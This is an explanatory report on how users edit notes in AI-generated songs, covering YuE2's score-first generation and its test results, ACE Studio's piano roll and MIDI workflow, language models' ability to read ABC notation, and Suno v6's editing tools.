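YuE2 has to generate all these missing parts when it makes the audio. The style description helps, but the lead sheet also has a large influence. In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) investigated where YuE2 forms a song's style. Xia also contributed to YuE2. They generated songs from 54 sets of lyrics, each in five styles: pop, metal, funk, blues and country. They supplied the style description to some stages and left it blank for others, and an automatic judge measured how well the audio fitted the intended style.

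About three quarters of the effect came from the score stage, even though the score has no drums or guitars. A metal song and a country song can differ in tempo, key, rhythm and melody before anyone chooses an instrument, and the later stages can arrange the song to match.

The score also influences the style of covers. When Yuan and colleagues requested an existing song in a contrasting style, the output's similarity to that style, measured automatically, was 0.474 without a score, 0.417 with the melody and 0.382 with melody and chords. A user who wants to turn a pop song into jazz may therefore have to edit the chords and rhythms as well as the style description. An edit meant only to fix the harmony could also shift the accompaniment toward another genre.

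### BACH, an earlier score-first system

Other teams had built systems that write a score first and then produce the audio before Symbolic CoT, though 量子位 calls it an original solution. Yuan and colleagues cite Seed-Music, a proprietary system from 2024 that turned lead sheets into songs. *Via Score to Performance* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2025) presented BACH, short for Bar-level AI Composing Helper.

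BACH's developers argue that a musician finds it easier to compose first and perform later than to improvise a finished song. A model that generates audio directly has to learn harmony, song structure, singing and instrumental playing all at once. Writing a score first separates the composing from the performance. YuE2 offers some support for this argument, because the same model can generate songs with or without a score. Experts preferred the songs made with a score in 49.3 percent of comparisons and those made without one in 34.6 percent, and the rest were ties.

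One pair of songs in the YuE2 paper suggests how a score might help. With a score, a four-note pattern from the verse returned an octave higher in the chorus, with longer notes at the ends of phrases. Without one, the verse repeated B, D, E, E with little variation and was less connected to the chorus. Yuan and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate their point, so it is weak evidence of how often a score has that effect.

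BACH uses its score differently from YuE2. A language model first turns the request into lyrics and style labels. BACH then writes an ABC score bar by bar, with separate vocal and accompaniment parts. A converter turns the score into MIDI. The software synthesizer FluidSynth plays the accompaniment, the singing synthesizer VOCALOID performs the vocal, and the program mixes the two.

This arrangement suits the example edit better because the accompaniment is already in the MIDI file, where a producer can see the piano's notes and change its G to an A. The synthesizer plays the notes in the file, so the untouched notes should sound as they did before. A YuE2 user can write only "Am" and has to accept however the chord is played in the new performance.

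The disadvantage is that a synthesizer adds little to the sound, so any delayed snare hit or change in a guitarist's touch has to be in the MIDI data. YuE2 learned such details from recordings. Wang and colleagues nevertheless reported that BACH beat Suno and other commercial systems in a 2025 comparison, in which 50 people rated 20 English songs from each system. Suno has released newer models since then, so the result doesn't show how BACH would compare with Suno v6 or ACE Music v1.

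## How does a user export MIDI and edit notes with ACE?

The detailed instructions for editing notes are for ACE Studio, the company's desktop program. November 2026 press coverage of ACE Music v1, which composes whole songs, describes an editable score but doesn't describe a menu for exporting it as MIDI. A user who wants to change one note of a generated song may therefore have to import the audio into ACE Studio and extract the notes there.

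### Making a song on the ACE Music website

The website has a simple mode called Inspiration and a Custom mode that lets the user set the melody and chords. 量子位's reviewer also had an AI assistant write the lyrics in Custom mode.

Setting the melody is the closest thing to a note edit in that review. A user can ask in advance for an A over an A minor chord, but this specifies a new song rather than editing an existing one. The reviewer doesn't explain how to enter the notes, or whether a user can put a finished song's melody back into the form with one note changed.

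The free plan allows ten songs a day, which use 20 credits. Songs come in pairs, so that is probably five requests. The Creator subscription costs $9.90 a month, or $7.90 a month if paid yearly, and covers up to 500 songs a month. A subscriber who uses all 500 pays about two cents a song. If a corrected version uses as many credits as a new song, a free user can try five corrections a day but can't download any of them.

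### Open questions about MIDI export

Both 量子位 and DoNews describe a score that the user can edit, but neither shows an editing screen or a download menu. They don't say whether the website exports MIDI, which plan would include it, or whether the file would hold only the melody or several parts. They also don't say which notes a user can change on the website, or whether changing one regenerates the whole song. YuE2 regenerates the whole song when a user changes a note, and the *YuE2* demonstration page has a "Copy ABC" button for its scores, but neither fact is evidence about ACE's website.

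If a subscriber does find a MIDI download, its notes may come from the planning score or from a transcription, which adds its own mistakes. To find out which, the subscriber can supply a melody in Custom mode and listen for a place where the singer departs from it. If the melody has A4 and the singer clearly sings G4, a file with note 69 (A4) at that point very probably came from the score. Note 67 (G4) would be less conclusive, because the model may have changed the melody when it wrote the score.

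### The piano roll in ACE Studio

ACE Studio's manual is much more specific. According to ACE Studio's *Editing Notes*, the piano roll has three tools for sung notes:

| Tool | Shortcut | What the user does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Note Mover | V | Double-click and drag to create a note, drag a note to move it, or drag either edge to change its length |
| Note Brush | B | Draw a series of notes |
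| Note Slicer | X | Click inside a note to split it, so that one syllable continues over both parts |

The arrow keys also move notes. Holding Shift with the up or down arrow moves them an octave, which helps when a transcription is in the wrong octave.

Notes snap to a rhythmic grid unless the user holds Ctrl, or Command on a Mac. By default, the grid becomes finer or coarser as the user zooms in or out, so the same note may snap to different positions at different zoom levels. To avoid this, the user can set a fixed grid of 1 to 16 cells per beat, using three for triplets.

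A vocal clip can hold only one note at a time, so harmonies need separate clips. If a user moves a note so that it overlaps the one before, the program shortens the earlier note. In the example bar, starting the third note a quarter of a beat early would cut the E before it from 480 ticks to 360.

This limit can also cause trouble when a user imports a MIDI file. ACE Studio turns overlapping notes into extra notes on the same syllable, so a file with the melody and piano chords on one track could produce an odd vocal line. Separating the melody before importing is safer.

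AI instruments have much the same piano roll. The manual's instrument page, also called *Editing Notes*, lists the mover and the brush but not the slicer. Instrument tracks accept both MIDI and MusicXML, a file format for sheet music, as 硅星人 found with the string piece. A "Unison" mode thickens an instrument's part, with controls for volume, timing offset and stereo width.

### Words, pronunciation and pitch

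Each sung note can carry only one syllable. ACE Studio's *How to generate AI singing voice from MIDI & lyrics?* explains that the program spreads a longer word over consecutive notes, so "tomorrow" would take three. To hold one syllable over several notes, the user types the syllable on the first note and a hyphen on each of the others. Changing a note's pitch therefore doesn't change the lyrics, but an added note needs either a new syllable or a hyphen.

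A music arranger who writes at Arranger For Hire found that users typing lyrics press the Tab key, rather than the space bar, to move to the next note. The program then chooses phonemes, the speech sounds in each syllable, and displays them above the notes. The arranger expects users to correct some of them by hand, which is useful for names and for words with more than one pronunciation, such as "live".

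John Walden (2024), who reviewed an earlier version of ACE Studio for the magazine Sound On Sound, describes finer controls. Shading inside each note shows how much of its length is consonant and how much is vowel, and the user can drag the boundary. The program also generates a pitch curve, which shows the voice's exact pitch over time. The user can redraw the curve to make the singer slide up to a note or reach it late, and can add or reshape vibrato with the mouse.

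Six other settings can vary during a phrase: breath, air, falsetto, tension, energy and formant. Formant changes the character of the voice and can make it sound more male or female. A lead sheet has no notation for these settings, so a user who starts from one has to add them in ACE Studio or accept the values the program sets.

### The one-bar edit in ACE Studio

Suppose the example bar already exists as MIDI, with the melody and the piano chord on separate tracks. The documented steps are then fairly short:

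1. Set the project to 120 beats per minute, and import the melody onto a vocal track by dragging in the MIDI file or using the File menu.
2. Enter four syllables, such as "stay with me now", one on each note. The third syllable, "me", falls on the G.
3. Click the third note and press the up arrow twice, which should take it from G4 through G♯4 to A4. The program plays each new pitch with a piano sound.
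4. Import the chord onto an instrument track and move its highest note, G3, up two semitones to A3.
5. Press play. ACE Studio renders the changed parts and sings "me" on the new pitch.

Before moving any notes, the user can enter the new chord in the program's chord track, and the piano roll will highlight the rows that belong to it. The highlighted rows include the new A but not the old G.

The slicer lets the producer change the pitch of only part of a note. If the producer splits the third note in half and raises the second part, the singer starts "me" on G and moves to A without repeating the word. Each half lasts a quarter of a second.

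In Walden's test, ACE's servers rendered the voice, so he needed an internet connection and had a short wait after each edit. That is slower than an ordinary synthesizer, which responds immediately, but he could hear a new syllable without generating a whole song. The software cost from $149 a year at the time.

### Using ACE Studio with a DAW

Many producers will already have the rest of the song in a DAW. ACE Bridge, a plug-in that runs inside the DAW, keeps the DAW and ACE Studio in time and sends ACE Studio's audio to the DAW, where the producer can mix the voice with everything else. The plug-in comes in the common AU and VST3 formats. According to the website AI Musicpreneur, it also uses ARA, a standard that lets a DAW and a plug-in share information about audio and timing.

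ACE Studio's *how to input melodies* describes a more manual way to move notes, in which the user exports a MIDI clip from the DAW and drags it into ACE Studio. The clip in the DAW is then a separate copy. If a flute in the DAW doubles the singer and the producer changes the sung G to an A in ACE Studio, the flute may still play G until someone corrects it too.

The user can also sing the melody instead of drawing it. They record a vocal, drag it onto a singer track, select the language and choose whether to keep the original pitch movements. The program converts the recording into notes and lyrics, which the user needs to check in the piano roll. ACE Studio's *Song Writing* suggests the same method for a tune hummed over chords or a beat.

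In 2024, Walden couldn't find a way to record MIDI directly into the program. A later Sound On Sound review of version 2.0 lists recording as one way to create MIDI clips.

### Taking a generated song into ACE Studio

None of these guides or reviews describes opening an ACE Music v1 score in ACE Studio. ACE Studio can read MIDI and MusicXML, so if ACE Music exports either format, the user could drag the file in. The user would need to convert ABC notation first.

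Without such an export, a subscriber could still edit the vocal notes with the tools that ACE Studio lists, but it would take more steps. They could download the finished song, separate it with Stem Splitter, and run the vocal stem through Vocal to MIDI, which transcribes the notes and lyrics. They could then correct the G in the piano roll and have one of the program's voices sing the line over the separated accompaniment. According to AI Musicpreneur, Vocal to MIDI can also export its result as MIDI. This is the only MIDI export from an ACE product that these sources describe.

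That file contains a transcription of the vocal line, with no bass, drums or piano chords. Walden recommends converting a clean recording without reverb, delay or harmonies, but a vocal separated from a finished song will often have all of these. The new singer will sound different from the original, so the producer may have to replace the whole vocal rather than one line. The piano's old C major chord is also still in the accompaniment stem, and Vocal to MIDI doesn't extract it.

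ACE Studio's own song generator is called "Inspire Me", according to Bedroom Producers Blog's *ACE Studio 2.0 is an AI music studio for AI-generated vocals, instruments* (2026), a post that ACE sponsored. 硅星人 reports that the program can also rework part of an audio track with AI, or generate a voice or instrument to match an existing clip. Neither article mentions that the results include a list of notes, so a song generated in ACE Studio may be as hard to edit note by note as one from any other generator.

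### Asking a language model to make the edit

Someone who can't read music may prefer to ask for "a sadder ending to the second line", which a language model can turn into a change in the score. A musician can then compare the old and new versions and catch any unwanted change before generating audio.

ACE's main demonstration is Claude's medley of Chinese hits, including 晴天 ("Sunny Day"), 童话 ("Fairy Tale") and 江南 ("Jiangnan"). The medley has 88 bars and lasts five minutes. If each bar has four beats, the tempo is about 70 beats per minute, which is normal for ballads, so the recording's length is plausible for the score.

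The 量子位 article doesn't explain how Claude sent its score to ACE Music, so a developer can't repeat the demonstration from the article alone. An older set of instructions for AI agents, skills.sh's *ace-music*, connects them to ACE Music's free online interface, but it uses ACE-Step 1.5, the wrong model for this purpose. The instructions' quick-start examples send a description, lyrics and a length in seconds, but no score.

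According to 硅星人, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also operate ACE Studio projects directly. The article gives no success rate.

#### A song rewritten through conversation

A case study in *YuE2* describes a longer series of edits, in which a researcher and a language-model agent turned a Mandarin pop song, *The Last Train*, into English jazz. The researcher listened to each version and asked for changes. The agent then revised the score, the style description or the lyrics, and YuE2 regenerated the whole song.

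They changed the harmony, melodic phrasing and lyrics, and added a saxophone interlude based on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". A user can request a saxophone in a style description, but it is much easier to specify its tune as notes in a score.

The published story has nine steps and fourteen recordings. At YuE2's average of 71 seconds per song, generating them all would take about 17 minutes, probably less time than the researcher needed to listen to them. The researcher also chose the final recording by ear. The team selected the steps for publication, so the story shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

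#### How well language models read ABC

*ABC-Eval* (2025) tested seven language models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI on 1,086 questions about ABC scores. GPT-5 had the best overall average, 55 out of 100. The individual tasks are more informative than the average, because some matter much more for editing than others:

| Task | GPT-5 | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Read the key, meter or basic note length | 100 | 98–100 |
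| Count the bars | 93 | 30–99 |
| Choose the next bar from four options | 50 | 27–50 |
| Put shuffled bars in order | 60 | 45–60 |
| Find the bars that contain errors | 24 | 6–27 |
| Identify the genre from four options | 30 | 23–35 |

Most of the models could read basic information and count bars, which an editor must do to handle a request such as "change the third note in bar 12". DeepSeek-chat counted the bars correctly in only 30 percent of the scores, while DeepSeek-reasoner, which works through a problem before answering, did so in 91 percent.

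The genre scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but an agent doesn't have to guess a genre that the user has already named. Choosing the next bar is harder than it looks because the three wrong options came from later in the same piece and could also sound reasonable. For shuffled bars, a complete answer in random order would average 50, so GPT-5's score of 60 is unimpressive.

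Error detection is the most relevant weakness. The test used 22 good scores with inserted mistakes, such as huge leaps, notes outside the key and bars of the wrong length. The models had to list every affected bar, and the best scored only 27. An agent with the same weakness could damage a score without detecting the error. For instance, it might write the edited bar as `"Am" C E A2 E |`, where the `2` makes the A last two beats and gives the bar five beats instead of four.

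The test was stricter than real editing because the models had to answer without explanation, and the researchers didn't prompt them to reason step by step. An agent that can run code could count the bars and add up the note lengths with an ordinary program, which would catch the five-beat bar every time. The program wouldn't show whether the new melody is any good or whether the agent chose the note the user meant.

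The seven models also date from 2025, and Claude was not among them. The medley and *The Last Train*, both from 2026, involved much longer tasks than any of these questions, but neither demonstration includes a count of mistakes. A user should still compare the old and new scores after each request, especially in bars the agent had no reason to change.

### What ACE does with users' edits

Edits in ACE Studio can become training data. ACE told 量子位 that by September 2026 it had recorded more than three million editing histories from professional work, with users' permission. According to 硅星人, each history records what the model generated, what the user kept, deleted or changed, and which version they finally chose.

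A finished recording contains much less of this information. If the model generated C, E, G, E and the producer changed the G to an A, the final audio contains only the A. The edit history also shows that a musician heard the G and rejected it, and perhaps that the chord changed at the same time. From many such examples, a model could learn which notes musicians tend to correct and what they replace them with.

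ACE has also collected about 500,000 pairs of songs, with the user's preference in each. They come from Inspire Me, which offers two finished songs for each request. ACE decides which pairs to keep based on how long the user listened, how many steps they took, whether they published the song and how many likes it received. These preferences concern whole songs, so they are less useful than the histories for learning about single notes.

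Guo Jing, ACE's chief executive, calls ACE Studio a natural factory for high-quality data. 硅星人 cites the benchmark results of ACEx, the model ACE trains on this data, as proof of the data's value. But the article doesn't compare ACEx with a version trained without the editing histories, so the data's contribution remains unknown.

Neither article quotes ACE's terms or explains how users give permission, whether recording is on by default, or whether users can later withdraw permission. These details matter to a songwriter with an unreleased song because a record of note edits may include the melody. Sound On Sound reports that Timedomain compensates the musicians and performers who contribute to its training data, but the articles on editing histories don't mention paying users for their edits.

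## Does the new recording follow the edited notes?

YuE2 usually follows an edited score. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, about five in six changed melody notes came out at the new pitch, and more than 90 percent of the other notes and chords stayed as written. ACE Music v1 may do better or worse than YuE2.

No comparable test of ACE Music v1 has been found. Its best-known result is the November ranking, in which it scored 1,160 points for songs with vocals and Suno v6 scored 1,144, according to 量子位. Listeners in that blind test chose the song they preferred and didn't check the singing against written notes, so a model could win without following its notes at all.

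A user could run a small test for free in ACE Music's Custom mode by specifying a tune with one surprising note, generating ten songs a day for two days, and counting the songs in which the singer gets that note right. If ACE Music v1 were as accurate as YuE2, the note would be right in about 17 of the 20 songs.

### Does the recording match the score?

A model that can't perform its own score won't perform a corrected one either. Yuan and colleagues tested whether YuE2 can perform its own scores, using 192 requests from real users, about half in Chinese and half in English. For each request, YuE2 wrote two scores and made a recording from each, then made two more recordings without a score. The researchers kept all 384 scores and 768 recordings rather than choosing the best.

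SheetSage2 transcribed every recording, and music experts corrected the transcriptions. The researchers then compared each score with the recording made from it, the recording made from the other score, and a recording made without a score. All three recordings had the same prompt and lyrics, so the comparison shows how much of the agreement comes from the score.

For melody, the measure is the smallest number of notes that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the written melody into the sung one:

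similarity = 1 − (changes needed ÷ notes in the longer melody)

If the score has C, E, A, E and the singer sings C, E, G, E, one note out of four needs replacing, so the similarity is 0.75. A note in the wrong octave counts as an error here, although it doesn't in SheetSage2's own benchmark scores. Timing doesn't affect the similarity. Chord similarity works the same way, but only the root and basic type of each chord matter, so C7 counts as the same chord as C.

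| Measure | Score's own recording | Recording from the other score | Recording without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | 0.946 | 0.216 | 0.206 |
| Chords | 0.925 | 0.247 | 0.190 |
| Rhythm of the sung notes | 0.940 | 0.612 | 0.588 |
| Exact key | 0.931 | 0.300 | 0.223 |
| Tempo within 8 percent | 0.987 | 0.681 | 0.537 |
| Order and content of sections | 0.780 | 0.155 | 0.124 |

In a song with 300 sung notes, a melody score of 0.946 means about 16 differences between the sheet music and the singing. The tune is still unmistakable, but a band that prints the sheet music should check it against the recording.

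The rhythm measure is an F1 score for the gaps between the starts of consecutive sung notes, measured in beats. A gap is correct if it is within an eighth of a beat of the written one, with a tighter limit for very short gaps. Pitch doesn't affect the score, so two unrelated melodies can score well if both have many one-beat gaps. This is why even the wrong recordings score about 0.6.

The tempo measure allows a wide margin of error, since a song written at 120 beats per minute would pass at anything from about 110 to 130. The average error was much smaller, about 1.4 percent, which is less than two beats per minute for that song.

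The recording from the other score might have much the same tune in a different key, so the researchers transposed each score by whatever interval gave the best match. The melody score for the other recording rose only to 0.315. Its chord score rose to 0.466, perhaps because many songs share the same few chord progressions.

The recordings matched the score's starting point less reliably. Section boundaries scored 0.872 when the researchers could shift the whole score earlier or later to line it up, and 0.536 when they couldn't. The singer may come in later than written, or SheetSage2 may have misplaced the first beat. A producer looking for bar 12 in the audio is therefore safer counting from a recognizable phrase than from the start of the file.

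### What happens after an edit

For the editing tests, Yuan and colleagues took the first score for each request, changed one feature at a time and regenerated the whole song. The lyrics, style description and settings stayed the same. They used two random seeds for each version and included unedited songs for comparison, which made 3,844 recordings in total.

| Edit | What the researchers changed | Scores edited | How often the recording followed |
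|---|---|---|---|
| Melody | Raised sung notes by two steps of the scale, in up to four bars of the first chorus | 190 | 84.2% of changed notes had the exact new pitch |
| Harmony | Moved chords to a new root in up to four bars of the first chorus, and in matching phrases | 181 | 79.5% of the edited chorus passage, by time, had the right chord |
| Rhythm | Swapped the lengths of neighboring quarter and eighth notes in up to four bars of the first chorus | 107 | 73.4% of the changed notes started at the new time |
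| Key | Moved the whole song up or down by two or five semitones | 191 | 90.6 out of 100, with partial credit for related keys |
| Tempo | Made the whole song 20% slower or faster | 191 | 95.7%, or 75.9% by a stricter measure |

The rhythm score understates how well the new recordings follow the edits. To check an edit, the software first had to find the edited notes in the transcription. It found them in only 80.4 percent of the pairs, and the rest counted as failures. Among the pairs it did find, 91.4 percent were correct. Plain synthesized MIDI with exactly the right rhythm scored 94.1 percent on the same test, so even a perfect singer would probably have scored below 100 percent.

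The two tempo figures differ because the first also counts a third, half, double or triple the requested speed as a match. Beat-detection software often reports one of these speeds instead of the true one, much as two people may tap their feet to the same song at different rates. Some of the gap may therefore come from detection errors rather than from YuE2.

The harmony edits in the test were harder than the one in the example bar. The researchers changed the chords but left the melody alone, so a C major chord under C, E, G, E might become F major (F, A and C), which contains only the first of those four notes. The producer in the example changes the melody to fit the new chord, and YuE2 may follow that edit more easily because it learned from songs in which the melody mostly suits the chords. The test edits were also extensive, covering 44 percent of the song on average after the researchers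 repeated them in matching phrases.

The other half of the test was whether everything else stayed the same:

| Edit | Unchanged melody that matched the score | Unchanged harmony that matched the score |
|---|---|---|
| Melody | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Harmony | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| Rhythm | 94.3% | 93.1% |

These figures are close to those for unedited songs, which were 94.6 percent for melody and 92.5 percent for chords. The measures aren't identical, but the similarity suggests that most of the errors are ordinary mismatches between the score and the audio, and that editing adds few more.

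The percentages compare the new recording with the written score, which the first recording didn't follow perfectly either. If the singer strays from the score in different places each time, about 12 percent of the notes could differ between the two recordings. A producer who wants to keep an unwritten note from the first recording can add it to the score before regenerating.

### What the singer in the example can expect

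Based on the test results, the producer's new A should come out correctly in about five out of six takes, and the A minor chord in about four out of five. If the two outcomes are independent, both should be correct in about two out of three takes.

The C and the two Es also have to stay the same. At 93 percent each, one take has about a 54 percent chance of getting the whole bar right, and three takes have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one good one. Three takes need less than four minutes at YuE2's average speed. Under the invented odds for regenerating a passage without a score, only one take in 80 would get all four notes right, not counting the chord.

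The real odds could be better or worse, because Yuan and colleagues raised whole passages by two scale steps and give no separate result for single-note edits, while the producer is moving one note by one step. Repeated takes may also all fail for the same reason. If the A is awkward to sing on that syllable, YuE2 might miss it every time, and the producer would do better to change the phrase.

A recording that follows the edited notes may still have wrong words, so the lyrics need checking too. Automatic speech recognition found errors in 18.4 percent of the speech sounds in unedited songs and 19.1 percent after melody edits. Changing the notes barely affected the lyrics, but both error rates are high, even if the software misheard some of the singing.

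### Keeping a tune through a change of style

Covers are a harder test because the notes come from an existing song and the requested style contrasts with it. Yuan and colleagues tested 948 songs, all absent from YuE2's training data. The matching software had to find another version of each song among more than 10,000 recordings.

YuE2 had a success rate of 71 percent, compared with 48 percent for SongEcho and 2 percent for ACE-Step 1.5. A second matching program found fewer matches (38, 17 and 1 percent), but the order was the same. SongEcho and ACE-Step 1.5 had the original audio, while YuE2 had only a score, the lyrics and a style description.

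Covers made with the score kept the tune but were rated lower on an automatic measure of musicality. The average was 5.10 with the full score, 5.49 without its chords and 5.69 with no score. For 91 percent of the songs, the covers without a score were rated higher. The original chords may not suit the new style.

### Does planning make a song sound worse?

Listeners seem to prefer YuE2's songs when the model writes the score itself. Yuan and colleagues compared songs made with and without a score, using the same model, prompts and lyrics. For each prompt, they made two songs each way and kept the one with fewer lyric errors from each pair. The judges had conservatory training or experience in audio AI research, and they didn't know which songs had been made with a score.

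The same panel compared YuE2 with Suno v6. YuE2 had an advantage in that test because software selected its best song from a larger set of eight.

| Criterion | Preferred with a score | Preferred without | Preferred YuE2 (best of eight) | Preferred Suno v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 49.3% | 34.6% | 31.6% | 59.3% |
| Musicality | 45.0% | 29.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| Fit to the prompt and lyrics | 37.0% | 26.1% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
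| Audio quality | 41.4% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Vocals | 41.4% | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.3% |
| Accompaniment | 42.5% | 30.7% | 28.7% | 51.7% |

The remaining answers were ties. The overall preference for planning is based on 211 judgments (p = 0.0070). If the experts had no real preference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 out of 1,000 such tests. The results for vocals and for fit to the prompt could more easily be chance.

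Four of the experts also judged the melodies and chords of 100 pairs of songs, with two judgments for each pair. They preferred the planned melody in 44.0 percent of cases and the unplanned one in 29.5 percent. They preferred the planned chords in 39.0 percent and the unplanned ones in 21.0 percent. The panel was small, but the result fits the idea that planning helps with composition.

The chords may be an important part of the plan. When YuE2 planned only the melody, experts preferred its songs to unplanned ones by 44.7 to 37.3 percent, a gap that could well be due to chance (p = 0.21). But a direct comparison of full and melody-only plans was also inconclusive.

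So planning doesn't seem to harm the sound, and the preference for planned songs extends to audio quality. The cover results are consistent with this, because in that experiment YuE2 had to use notes from another song in a style they weren't written for. An edited score falls somewhere between these two cases. Most of it is still YuE2's own plan, but rewriting half the chords makes it more like the scores in the cover experiment.

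YuE2's loss to Suno v6 can't show how much planning helps or hurts, because the systems differ in much more than whether they write a score. It does show that a user who chooses YuE2 for its editable notes may have to accept a less appealing song. The two were almost even on audio quality, but Suno v6 did much better on musicality and accompaniment, so cleaner sound alone wouldn't close the gap.

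Choosing from more songs did not help YuE2 much either. When its entry was chosen from only two songs, it lost to Suno v6 by 51.0 to 31.0 percent, so its share was almost the same as with eight. The choice among eight depended mainly on SongBench, an automatic judge of song quality. SongBench gave YuE2's best-of-eight songs a higher average score than Suno v6's songs, 6.96 against 6.56, but the experts preferred Suno v6.

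Edited songs scored between 6.64 and 6.73 on SongBench, compared with about 6.7 for unedited ones, and Yuan and colleagues present this as evidence that editing preserves quality. SongBench would probably detect a badly damaged song, but its scores didn't match experts' judgments of Suno v6, so it could also miss a chorus that has become less convincing after an edit. No listening test compared songs before and after editing.

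### Can the same transcriber train the model and test it?

Yuan and colleagues used SheetSage2 to write the scores for YuE2's training, then used it again to transcribe the songs in these tests. The tests could therefore miss a mistake that SheetSage2 makes both times. For example, it might often write a breathy G4 as G3, an octave too low. YuE2 could then learn to perform a written G3 as a breathy G4, which SheetSage2 would again transcribe as G3. The test would count this as a match, even though a musician would hear the note an octave too high.

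Yuan and colleagues used SheetSage2-Prober for some of the measurements, to check edited melodies, rhythms and keys. This doesn't solve the problem, because SheetSage2 was trained on the Prober's labels and the two may well make similar errors.

The expert corrections are a better answer, because a musician who listens carefully should notice a wrong octave, whatever the software wrote. But correcting a draft is different from transcribing a song from scratch, because a plausible wrong note is easy to accept. The job was also large, since the editing tests alone required transcriptions of about 3,000 recordings. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many notes the experts changed, or whether they could see the intended score as they worked, which might have made them more inclined to hear the notes in it.

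Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the transcriber's accuracy in this way. All the recordings went through the same process, yet melody similarity was 0.946 for the right recording and 0.216 for the wrong one. Both scores had a usable melody in 188 of the 192 prompts, and in all 188, comparing melodies matched the two recordings to the correct scores. Comparing chords also worked every time, on a nearly identical set of 188 prompts. A shared bias could raise the figure for the right recording, but it is very hard to see how it could create the whole gap.

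The tempo edits and the covers also help, because other software measured them. Neither checks individual notes, though.

The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding that YuE2 follows its scores. The researchers also developed the agreement measures on the same recordings they report, so they could have chosen definitions that happened to suit those songs. They tried other tolerances, and halving the rhythm tolerance left the result at exactly 0.940. But SheetSage2 puts notes on a quarter-beat grid, so most errors are at least a quarter of a beat, and a tighter tolerance would catch few more.

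A more convincing test would use new prompts and a sample of songs that musicians transcribe by ear, without seeing the score or a draft. Fifty edited choruses would be enough to show whether 84 percent is about right.

### Voice, timbre and mix

None of these tests measured whether the edited song had the same singer. Each edit produces a new performance, and a different singer could perform every note correctly and get a perfect score for preserving the melody. SongBench can't show whether the singer changed either, because it rates the quality of the song, and a new voice may be just as good.

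Keeping the style description the same should help, since Yu and colleagues count playing techniques and vocal expression as part of style. But a description such as "a warm female voice" fits many singers, so the voice may still change. If the producer also edits the description, for instance to make the chorus sadder, the voice and instruments may change along with the notes.

The choice of audio decoder may also matter. M-A-P ran its reported benchmarks with a decoder it now labels "legacy", and it offers another for listening. A producer who compares two versions of a song should use the same decoder for both, or some of the difference in sound may come from the decoder instead of the edit.

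Yuan and colleagues already have the recordings needed to test whether the voice changes when the notes are edited. Speaker-recognition software could compare the voice before and after each edit, and the two unedited takes of each song would show how much the voice varies when the score stays the same. Without such a test, a producer who likes a particular voice should save the first recording before changing any notes, because the new recording may have a different voice.

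## How is a song edited in Suno v6, and how does the work differ from ACE's?

Suno v6 turns a prompt into a recording with no score, so a user who wants to edit notes has to supply them before generating the song or recover them from the audio afterward. ACE Music v1 writes the notes before it generates any audio. Suno users can edit notes in the piano roll that Suno's browser-based production program gained in August 2026, and Suno's song generator began accepting MIDI files in November.

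### Editing a song in plain words

Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026 as a family of three models. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), presents v6 itself as the precise and reliable flagship, and v6-wild as a less predictable model for exploring ideas. Both require a paid Pro or Premier plan. The third model, v6-mini, is faster and free. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, Suno built the family from scratch and trained it on licensed Warner music and data from its own users.

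Users edit a song by describing the change. Shulman's examples include having a gospel choir sing the chorus and replacing the word "love" with "light", each without changing the rest of the song. This would help users who regenerate a whole song to fix one word and end up with a different singer. Shulman gives no figures for how often such edits work.

"Love" and "light" have one syllable each, so either can be sung on the same note. Replacing "love" with "tomorrow" is harder because three syllables have to go where there was one. v6 would have to change the melody or squeeze the syllables in, and the user has no list of notes for choosing between the two. In ACE Studio, the user decides which note gets each syllable.

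Shulman writes that v6 understands more of the language musicians use, and lists vocals, instrumentation, structure, mood, references and overall feel. None of his examples mentions a note or a chord. A user can still type "make the third note of the chorus an A", but would have to check the result by ear.

Suno also has more conventional tools. Inferse's *How to Use Suno to Make and Refine a Song* (2026) lists replacing a section, changing lyrics, extending or cropping the song, and adding fades. It recommends making one change at a time, which is sensible when each change produces new audio, because otherwise it is hard to tell which request caused an unwanted difference.

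Suno retired its previous models when it introduced v6. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* warns that extensions, remixes and covers of existing songs now run on the new models and may sound different. A new ending for an older song could therefore sound noticeably different from the verses before it. The original stays in the user's library, so a failed attempt uses up only credits.

### The piano roll in Suno Studio 2.0

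Suno Studio is Suno's browser-based DAW. Version 2.0 came out on 13 August 2026. Henry Phipps (2026), in *Introducing Studio 2.0*, calls MIDI the feature users had requested most. Only Premier subscribers can use Studio. Dubspot's *Suno Studio 2.0 Adds MIDI, a Synth, and Unlimited Stem Export* gives the price as $30 a month, or $24 a month when billed annually.

MIDI tracks sit on the same timeline as audio tracks. Suno's *MIDI in Studio* explains that double-clicking a MIDI clip opens a piano roll with the same basic note edits as Ableton Live, including quantizing and changing velocity. A "scale assist" option highlights the notes in the song's key.

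Every new MIDI track comes with a wavetable synthesizer, which plays the notes with sounds made from short stored waveforms. The user can choose a preset or design a sound. At launch, MIDI could play only through Suno's own synthesizer, according to *AI编曲控制台Suno Studio 2.0发布* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Studio doesn't load VST or Audio Units plug-ins, the two common formats for software instruments, so a producer who owns a violin library can't use it there.

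The synthesizer responds as soon as the user moves a note, but it can't sing. For a voice or a more realistic instrument, the user asks Studio for an audio "cover" of the MIDI clip, and Suno's generator performs the notes. Phipps describes this as using a MIDI clip as a prompt. According to IT之家, the user can also play a few chords as a prompt and have Suno continue the melody or write a contrasting section.

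Suno says users can also request MIDI clips in Studio's chat bar, along with audio clips and changes to the arrangement. A user can therefore ask for a four-bar bass line as notes, correct it on the piano roll, and then turn it into audio. ACE Music v1 follows the same order, but it writes a score for the song in one go, while a Studio user has to repeat the process for each part and make the parts fit together.

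Phipps seems to expect users to leave much of the note editing to the chat bar as well. In a demonstration that IT之家 describes, he corrected some wrong notes and quantized them by hand, then admitted that the chatbot should do this.

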